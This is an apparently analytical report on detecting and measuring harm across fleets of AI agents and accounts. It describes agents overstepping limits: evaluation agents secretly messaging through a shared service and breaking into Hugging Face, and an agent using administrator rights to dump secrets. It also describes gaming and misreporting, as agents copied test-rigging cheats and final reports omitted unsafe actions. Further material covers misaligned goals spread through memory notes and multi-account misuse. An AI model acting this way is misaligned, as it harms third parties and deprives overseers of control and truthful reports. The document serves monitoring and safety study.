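In July 2026, OpenAI agents attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, exchanged messages through a shared internal service, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models.

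All of this happened in internal training and evaluation, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so it is a poor guide to how often customers' agents do such things. In later tests, OpenAI found that its standard product setup and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved used a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents,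 so those exchanging messages were a small minority.

The agents communicated through a service meant to supply them with software packages. An agent in one run could use it to leave a note for agents in other runs. OpenAI had several chances to notice before July 19. The last column of this table lists measures chosen in hindsight.

| Date | What people saw | What they had not connected | Fleet-wide measure that might have shown it |
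|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Nothing yet. An agent left a note asking others for a missing file | Other agents found similar notes the next day and began leaving their own | Agents writing to a service meant for downloads |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | What this meant for other runs; leaders of the July response were unaware of the board | Number of separate runs reading one another's notes |
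| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an evaluation that was using the service as a message board | Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before | New administrator accounts, and all runs using the same service |
| July 4–5 | The service failed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found the administrator access | The outage, the message board and the staff observation in May | Share of the service's traffic that was ordinary package downloads |
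| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | The break-in that Hugging Face had announced on July 16 | Outside connections from all evaluations, grouped by destination |

The first note asked for a missing file, which is harmless in most settings, so a monitor that read only that session might reasonably have passed it. The note mattered because agents in other runs found the board and used it. An operator could see this collective anomaly only by linking the agents' sessions.

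Responders identified the message board on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Agents had set up a new board by July 8. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on July 11. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20, nine days after it began.

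### Which measures might have worked

Traffic on the shared service looks like the most promising measure, because checking it doesn't require reading transcripts. METR's data came from a part of the service that held about 20 million entries by July 20, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages and files that the agents exchanged. In an initial inspection of the rest, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. That data comes from the second board, so the share of ordinary use may have been different in May or June. An alert on the first file an agent wrote to the service would have fired earlier, on April 20, though it might also fire for many harmless mistakes.

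Another promising measure is whether odd behaviour is concentrated on particular tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks before the July runs and compared refused connections or unusual tool calls on those tasks with those on the rest. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had more reasoning effort available, which means long runs on unsolved tasks deserved the closest attention.

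A plain count of unauthorised messages might have been misleading. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they didn't run on these evaluations, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The 99.9% coverage OpenAI had reported in March applied to its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved its monitor's recall for these behaviours after studying the incident.

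Better detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because people saw the May and June signals and the evaluations still continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI wrote "should" instead of "could" in its summary post of the same day. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during testing. A shared list of incidents, sorted by the service involved, would have shown three reports about the same package service in six weeks. Such a list would take little effort to keep, but it would help only if somebody had the authority to stop a run.

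The incident also shows why an operator shouldn't treat every misbehaving agent as a separate failure. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The 700 attackers were closer to a single event than to independent cases, so an estimate that treated them as independent would have too narrow a confidence interval.

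METR's figures depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to read the transcripts because many were millions of tokens long. They expect that it made errors they didn't catch. The dataset also covered only agents that had used the board, so there is no comparison group for estimating how much the board changed their behaviour.

### Experiments on cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this directly by controlling what each agent saw of other agents' work. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. The honest options were to submit correct code and fail, or to stop and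 report the problem. Agents cheated by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected.

In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which each submission carried the label "accepted" or "rejected". The main results come from several different experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
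| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

An agent that seems reliable when tested alone can therefore still cheat nearly every time in a team. This is a serious problem for pre-release forecasts of harm rates if the developer tests agents one at a time but customers run them in groups.

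In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the shared instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The shared record then gave other agents cheats to copy.

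Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. The AI reviewer in the study approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Reversing an acceptance after an audit reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An operator that flags a bad session but leaves its output where other agents can read it may record a successful detection while the cheating keeps spreading. Deleting the rejected code seems the obvious thing to try, but Vaid didn't test whether it would stop the copying.

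Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the previous round's code from six neighbours. Nothing was labelled "accepted". In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. In a separate team experiment, warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20% if it was unlabelled. A short detection lag therefore matters more when agents share work, because each accepted cheat makes the next one harder to prevent.

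The gap between 44% and 2% doesn't by itself prove copying. Vaid didn't choose which agents would have cheating neighbours, apart from those next to the planted cheater, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its neighbours to cheat too. The experiments with planted records are stronger evidence because Vaid controlled what each agent saw and changed one feature at a time.

The experiment also illustrates the design effect. It involved 9,167 agents by Vaid's count, but only 12 networks, so it had little power to show whether a network's shape matters. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in tightly clustered ones, a difference that could be chance.

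Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The habit of cheating seems to carry over to new problems in some settings but not in others. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not.

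### Spread through memory

Agents can also influence one another without running at the same time. Many agent systems have persistent memory, notes that an agent writes in one session and the system loads into later ones. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful goal could pass between agents this way with no outside attacker.

Each trial had two sessions. In the first, an agent had a system prompt that made it misaligned, but it lacked a tool or permission it needed to act. In the second, an agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task inherited the first agent's notes and had the means to act. In one scenario, the first agent came to regard a team's wiki folder as a security risk but couldn't delete files. It left a note, and a later agent that could delete files removed the folder, which was the team's only copy.

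Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent carried out the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal explicitly. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, the figure was 18%. Without a misaligned prompt in the first session, it never happened. (Das and colleagues tested an eleventh model, Claude Fable 5, but left it out of these averages because safety filters blocked most of its scenarios.)

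The notes could remain effective across many sessions. Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. Of the eight model and scenario pairs in which those sessions added many notes of their own, five still produced the harmful action at close to the maximum rate after all 100. In two others, an agent in a later session recognised the note as suspicious. In one of those, the agent added a warning to the memory, and the harmful action stopped.

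Misbehaviour that spreads through shared memory is hard to trace when each session is monitored separately. One session may do nothing harmful except leave a note that leads a later session to take a harmful action. By then, the log of the first session may have expired. Recording which session wrote each note would let an investigator find every later session that loaded it. Shared memory can also distort a comparison between an old and a new model, because agents on the new model may act on notes that the old one left behind.

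Das and colleagues compared defences in 156 combinations of scenario and model. An AI auditor that read each note before it was stored reduced the harmful outcome from 71% of runs to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11%, though agents then left notes in ordinary files instead. The auditor saw only the text of the note and did worst when the goal resembled a normal workplace policy. Checking whether an action makes sense for the current task might work better, but Das and colleagues didn't test this.

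Das and colleagues stress that their results show this can happen, not how often it does. They searched automatically for prompts that would produce the behaviour, so the 58% and 18% are useless as estimates for ordinary agents. Vaid's experiments suggest that ordinary notes spread misbehaviour much less. When a fresh agent received only the notes of an agent that had seen a cheat accepted, it cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% without that exposure. With at most 168 agents in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

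### How strong the spread is in real fleets

Nobody knows how much of the misbehaviour in the Hugging Face incident spread from agent to agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that did may have been unusually willing to join in, so the 90% participation rate among the board's established users probably overstates how likely an ordinary agent would be to take part. OpenAI also found agents that saw the board, judged the activity to be wrong and declined to join.

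Two attempts to recreate the start of the incident suggest that agents readily begin communicating. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), 11 of 35 agents that lacked a key for their task posted requests for it, the first about a minute after the run began, and all 35 read other agents' posts. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The researchers describe this as possible "crude evidence" that training agents to work together could increase unwanted coordination. However, asking for help is very different from joining an attack.

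Logs from real use are hard to interpret because agents with the same task will behave alike even if they never communicate. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) examines the public records of agents that coordinated on a wiki, an incident reported that September. The obvious analysis, comparing how often agents edited the same page at about the same time with the rate in randomly shuffled data, gave a p-value of about 0.0005. This looked like strong evidence of coordination, but the paper uses the case to demonstrate four pitfalls in such analyses. More generally, if an operator launched a hundred agents at nine o'clock with similar tasks, their edits would cluster in time for that reason alone, and a shuffle that ignored the launch time would make them look coordinated.

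Results also vary between models and settings. Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. It is still unknown how often a first cheat appears in a working fleet, or how often other agents would see it.

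An operator could measure the spread in its own fleet with a randomised test that prevents agents in half of the groups from seeing one another's work. The test should randomise whole groups, because agents within a group influence each other. Suppose shared work raises the harm rate from 1% to 2%. If agents were independent, the test would need about 2,300 agents in each half, or nine groups of 256, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1 in both halves, it would need about 240 groups in each.

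## Misuse spread over many accounts

Harmful sessions can come in groups even when agents never influence one another, because one person or organisation may be running all of them. An abuser can divide the work among many accounts and sessions so that each one looks ordinary.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operator of a network of more than 20 dating apps spread misuse over many accounts in 2026. The operator advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude played about three-quarters of the people on them. In two weeks of April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in about 2.36 million messages. The operator's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception. In a few sampled exchanges, the model's reasoning mentioned harm, for example after a user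 disclosed a serious illness, but the model stayed in character.

### Why reviewing single sessions misses it

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 accounts that each run ten sessions a month. One person controls 200 of the accounts and uses all 2,000 of their sessions for a single fraud. The requests look so ordinary that the monitor flags only 2% of them, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The operator investigates any account with three or more flags in a month.

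There is an 84% chance that none of the fraudster's 200 accounts reaches three flags, while about 11 innocent accounts reach three by chance. Investigating every account with at least one flag would catch about 37 of the fraudster's accounts, along with 9,500 innocent ones.

If the operator knew that the 200 accounts belonged together, it could add up their flags. It would find about 40 in 2,000 sessions, where harmless use would produce 20. That is 4.5 standard deviations above the count expected from harmless use, so the group would stand out clearly as a collective anomaly. The operator could detect this with the same monitor by pooling weak evidence it already had.

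Spreading misuse over many accounts also distorts the abuse rate, because the rate depends on whether you count accounts or people. In this fleet, 0.2% of accounts are abusive, but if everyone else has one account each, only about 0.001% of people are. Counting accounts can also understate the share of people who are abusive, since several people may use one account. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

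To estimate the number of abusers, an operator can use the weighting by chance of selection described earlier. A random tenth of all accounts would include about 20 of the fraudster's 200. Each sampled account represents ten accounts, and each of those counts as 1/200 of a person, so the estimate is 20 × 10 ÷ 200 = 1 person. This works only if the operator links the accounts correctly. If it mistakes the 200 accounts for four unrelated groups of 50, the estimate becomes four people.

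### How providers link accounts

Providers look for things that unrelated customers seldom share, such as payment details, network addresses, matching bursts of activity or nearly identical requests. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the evidence also included request metadata and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

One shared feature is rarely enough, because the number of possible pairs is enormous. A fleet of 100,000 accounts contains about 5 billion pairs, of which the fraudster's 200 accounts make up 19,900. Suppose those accounts all share several features, while unrelated pairs share each one with a probability of one in 1,000:

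| Features that must match | Coincidental pairs | Share of matching pairs that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 million | 0.4% |
| Two | 5,000 | 80% |
| Three | 5 | Nearly 100% |

The table assumes that the features are independent, which they often aren't. Colleagues at one company may share a payment card, a network and working hours, and may all paste in the same template. Linking therefore identifies accounts that probably belong together, but someone still has to check whether the group is doing anything wrong. Mistakes can also do more harm than with single accounts, since one bad link could get a whole company suspended.

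### Clio

Anthropic's Clio, from December 2024, looked for groups in the content of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. A language model describes each conversation in a sample, for example by the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar descriptions. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into groups.
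3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which an analyst can explore on a map.

On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. The sample size for this result is the number of groups, not the 5,000 conversations. If there were 100 groups (an assumed figure), then by the rule of three, up to 3% of groups could still contain private information.

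For safety work, Anthropic switched off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and let a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. They found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

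These cases show that the method can find coordinated abuse, but not what share of it the method finds. The 94% figure doesn't measure that share either, because it comes from a test of sorting by topic. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio isn't useful for rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio covered only conversations, so it couldn't show what happened in the world afterwards.

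### Hierarchical summarisation

Anthropic developed a second method for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a desktop. An agent that clicks a button on a website might be testing the site or defrauding advertisers as part of a click farm, and one click looks the same in both cases. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025, explain how the company dealt with this:

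1. A model summarises each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
3. Staff read the most worrying reports. If they agree that something looks wrong, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

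The random sample in the third step matters because the citations show reviewers only what the model picked to support its conclusion.

Anthropic staff judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. At that rate, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 that were not accurate enough. Those errors would probably do little damage to a report on a repetitive click farm, but they could hide a single serious act. The second-stage reports were harder to test. The team compared the reports' harm ratings with human judgements but published no recall figure.

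The model also had instructions to flag obvious harm outside its list, and it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives that way. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse the team had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam.

Clio gives a shallow view of many users, which complements the detailed view of one user that hierarchical summarisation gives. Neither method is sure to detect the fraud across the 200 accounts, because Clio might group it with similar harmless requests, and a report on one account would cover only ten sessions. An operator that had already linked the accounts could put all their summaries into one report.

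By September 2026, Anthropic was using request data and signs of irregular activity to find networks of resold accounts. It then tried to trace each network to an organisation so that it could act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one at a time. It had also trained classifiers to recognise attempts to copy its models, and could require suspicious users to verify their identity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the company had expanded its classifiers and activation probes for hacking and was developing signals for agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own.

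### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to distill Claude, so that counts as abuse here. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude.

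That is about 670 exchanges per account, or about seven a day if we assume they were spread over three months, which is normal for a programmer. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. The pattern appeared only when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some of the copying was harder to isolate because one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed it with other customers' requests.

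The September report gives much larger figures for some of the same companies and names others, including Alibaba:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February (at least) | Exchanges reported in September (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million from May to July |

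The growth is hard to interpret because the February figures have no start or end dates and Anthropic had since improved its detection. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly linked network may serve several organisations.

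Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours. The February post doesn't say when Anthropic first noticed the other two campaigns, how long any of the three had gone undetected, or what share of all Claude traffic they made up. Nobody can say how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed.

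Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Reports from other developers offer some support. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. Google (2026) also reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models.

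### An espionage campaign run with Claude Code

The second case involved far fewer targets but more serious harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the systems of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these intrusions succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

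The attackers' software split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate agents. It kept track of the whole attack outside the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

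Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, which is impossible for a person typing but not unusual for software, so speed alone would be a poor sign of misuse. Counting hacking techniques wouldn't have singled out the group either. Guru and colleagues later gave it their maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones.

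After the detection, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It didn't publish the number of accounts or sessions, or the campaign's start date, so the detection lag is unknown. It could see only the group's use of Claude, not what the group did with other tools. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so an investigator who counted successes from its reports in the transcripts would have overstated them.

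### Newer reports from OpenAI and Google

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the Russian campaign set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published appeared to be these employees' own research. A provider that looked for repetitive AI-written text would have missed that research, and honest employees may leave no sign of bad intent in any log.

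Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave noisy forensic traces. If those traces are mostly on the victims' machines, the victims may notice an attack before the model's developer does.

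### What privacy protections cost

Privacy is a strong objection to linking accounts, because the provider must keep and combine records about people, including those who have done nothing wrong. Conversations with AI contain medical worries, business plans and passwords, and a system built to find fraudsters could also be used to find dissidents. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The copying cases also exposed third parties, because some of the companies had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude, including names and email addresses.

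One reply is that analysts need to see only summaries of groups. This protects people reasonably well if the summaries don't reveal private information, which other researchers have begun to test. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract such information from Clio's output. But a provider can't work out which accounts to suspend from a group summary. Anthropic had to lift Clio's main protections for enforcement, so privacy there depends on who has access and what rules they follow.

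Minimum group sizes hide small groups, whether harmless or not. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. If the operator in the earlier example analysed a random 2% of its million sessions, the sample would contain about 40 of the fraudster's 2,000 sessions, so the system would usually discard the group. Analysing all million sessions would fix this for about $490 at Clio's 2024 cost per conversation, though long agent transcripts would cost more. Even a full analysis would miss an abuser who ran only 30 sessions.

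Retention limits protect people against leaks and later misuse of the data, but they weaken the evidence against slow campaigns. If the fraudster's 2,000 sessions were spread over ten months and the operator deleted transcripts after one month, it would hold at most about 200 of them at a time. Those 200 would produce about four flags on average, compared with two for the same number of harmless sessions, and harmless use produces four or more about 14% of the time. Keeping flagged transcripts for longer, as Anthropic does, helps only partly, because 98% of the fraudster's sessions are never flagged.

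The operator could delete the text after a month and keep only the flag counts and the links between accounts. That would preserve the statistical signal, but reviewers could no longer read the old sessions to check whether the group was innocent. The remaining data would still be a long-term record of who is connected to whom, and some customers would object to that.

Agreements to store nothing protect confidential work best, but they also make misuse hardest to detect. In May 2026, Anthropic found a platform that used a service with such an agreement to hide its content while giving life scientists access from countries where Claude isn't available. Anthropic banned the accounts it could identify, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that stored nothing. Anthropic now argues that providing advanced biology capabilities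 safely requires some data retention and checks on who the users are. This seems right for the few areas where one missed case could be catastrophic, but the argument is much weaker for keeping everyone's coding sessions.

### Why banned accounts are not an abuse rate

Companies often report how many accounts they have banned. Like the incident counts discussed earlier, these figures have no denominator, and they depend on the provider's detection as well as on abuse:

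accounts banned = abusers × accounts per abuser × share of those accounts that the provider finds and bans

If a provider's monitoring fails, bans fall and the platform looks safer.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, so the total number of bans was higher. The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are doing more dangerous things, but say better detection may explain part of the rise.

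They also found that 80% of these actors had misused Claude Code. This figure doesn't show how common abuse is among Claude Code users, or whether they are more abusive than other users. That comparison would require knowing what share of all accounts use Claude Code. Coding sessions may also leave more of the detail that the study required, which would raise their share of the sample.

These accounts and the 24,000 from the February copying case would total almost 25,000, of which 97% were linked to three companies. A provider could make such totals more informative by also publishing the number of separate actors, how many sessions they ran and the total number of sessions in the same period.

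## Why median task quality is not enough, and what further evidence is needed

Companies usually describe their agents by how well they do a typical task, using figures such as a benchmark score, an average user rating or a median rating, which is the rating of the middle session when sessions are ranked from worst to best. These figures help customers decide whether an agent is worth paying for, but they are nearly useless for estimating serious harm, which occurs in a tiny share of sessions far from the middle.

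Suppose two fleets each run a million sessions a month, and the median session in both scores 85 out of 100. Ten sessions in the first fleet are seriously harmful, compared with 10,000 in the second. Harm is a thousand times as common in the second fleet, but 10,000 sessions are only 1% of the total, and lowering the scores of the worst 1% doesn't change the median. The average is only slightly more informative. If every harmful session scored 0 instead of 85, harm would lower the second fleet's average by 0.85 points, and a change of reviewers could easily do the same.

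Harmful sessions don't always get low ratings, either. If an agent fixes a bug by switching off a security check, a user who never learns that the check is off may rate the session highly.

### Expected harm

An operator can combine how often harm occurs with how bad it is:

expected harm = sessions × sum over severity levels of (harm rate at that level × average cost of a case)

The table applies this to two fleets of a million sessions a month, with assumed costs:

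| Severity | Cost of a case | Fleet A: cases | Fleet A: expected harm | Fleet B: cases | Fleet B: expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: an unrequested change that someone has to undo | $20 | 200,000 | $4 million | 100,000 | $2 million |
| Moderate: deleted data that staff can restore | $5,000 | 100 | $0.5 million | 100 | $0.5 million |
| Severe: a leak of customer records | $2 million | 1 | $2 million | 10 | $20 million |
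| Total | | 200,101 | $6.5 million | 100,110 | $22.5 million |

Fleet B misbehaves half as often, and its typical session is probably better, but its expected harm is about 3.5 times as high. The harm from nine extra sessions a month is greater than the entire difference.

A random sample of 20,000 sessions from fleet B would contain no severe case 82% of the time. The upper bound from the rule of three would then be 150 severe cases a month, which would cost $300 million. Most of the uncertainty about total harm would therefore come from severe cases, and the operator would need evidence beyond the sample to narrow it.

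The costs are uncertain too. An operator can use wages to estimate the cost of undoing a change, but it has no good way to put a monetary value on the harm from a false statement in a murder investigation. When costs are this uncertain, a separate rate for each severity level is more useful than a total, because readers can apply their own cost estimates.

### Are better agents also safer?

If quality and safety went together, a high median would be indirect evidence of safety. One reason to expect this is that many harmful actions are mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, and more capable agents make fewer of them. They should also be better at following instructions, including safety instructions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on with its task, had generally become less common across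 its production models. Its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates. But Claude Mythos 5, a very capable model, did unusually badly on related tests, so the trend isn't reliable enough to replace measurement.

A more basic problem is that an agent can break a rule while completing a task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass-or-fail score omits the information needed to notice this. They cite a 2025 study by Levy and colleagues of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. Nearly 40% of the tasks the agents completed involved a policy violation. At that rate, an agent that completed 60% of its tasks would complete only about 36% of all its tasks within the rules.

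Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline customers simulated by a language model. They measured the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all five attempts. (An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would score 59%.) In the logs, they found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, and in others the instructions were ambiguous or the database was wrong. Leaving those tasks out raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the published benchmark had made the agents look much less capable than they were.

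The score also didn't show a difference in safety. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the policy, for example by granting a refund that the customer wasn't entitled to. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite a similar score. Thirteen tasks are too few to trust the exact ratio. But real customers would soon discover which agent gave in, and an airline that had compared only task scores would not have known about the difference when it chose.

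Kirgis and colleagues argue that a good outcome is not enough to make a shortcut a success, because people run benchmarks to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working when conditions change. For example, an agent that never asks customers to confirm a cancellation can pass every test in which the request is clear, but may cancel the wrong flight when a customer phrases the request badly.

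Log analysis can also be wrong. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for faulty τ-Bench tasks, they found at least 23 of the 25 that people had identified, but between a quarter and a third of their flags were wrong. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking an AI judge's labels against human ones on transcripts not used to write its instructions. They also note that the right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on the purpose. Someone searching for deleted databases should mainly avoid missing cases, because a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms.

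Even if better agents had lower harm rates, total harm could still rise because people use better agents more. If the harm rate halves while the number of sessions quadruples, the number of harmful sessions doubles. Companies also tend to give better agents harder jobs and wider permissions, which makes each harmful session more damaging.

### Unsafe reactions to ordinary errors

Some sessions go well only because nothing unexpected happens. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) tested what agents do when something ordinary goes wrong. The researchers ran agents in isolated containers that simulated seven problems, such as a missing file, a refused permission or a web page that no longer existed. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to misbehave.

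An AI judge found that the agent took or planned at least one unsafe step of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a simulated error (65%). Agents searched through unrelated files, bypassed access limits and emailed strangers for missing data. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same judge found only one such step. Testing only without errors would therefore have given an estimated rate of about 0.25%.

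In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file. It searched the computer, found a log showing that it could use administrator rights, and used them to print every setting and secret stored in its environment. The file's secret value was among them, so the agent returned the correct answer without opening the file. A grader that checked only the answer would have passed this run, even though the agent had also exposed the researchers' OpenAI access key.

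Users often couldn't have known about the medium- and high-severity behaviours, because across all models the agents' final reports left out about half of them, including 41% of those the agents had successfully carried out. User ratings are therefore weak evidence of safety, even when users are careful.

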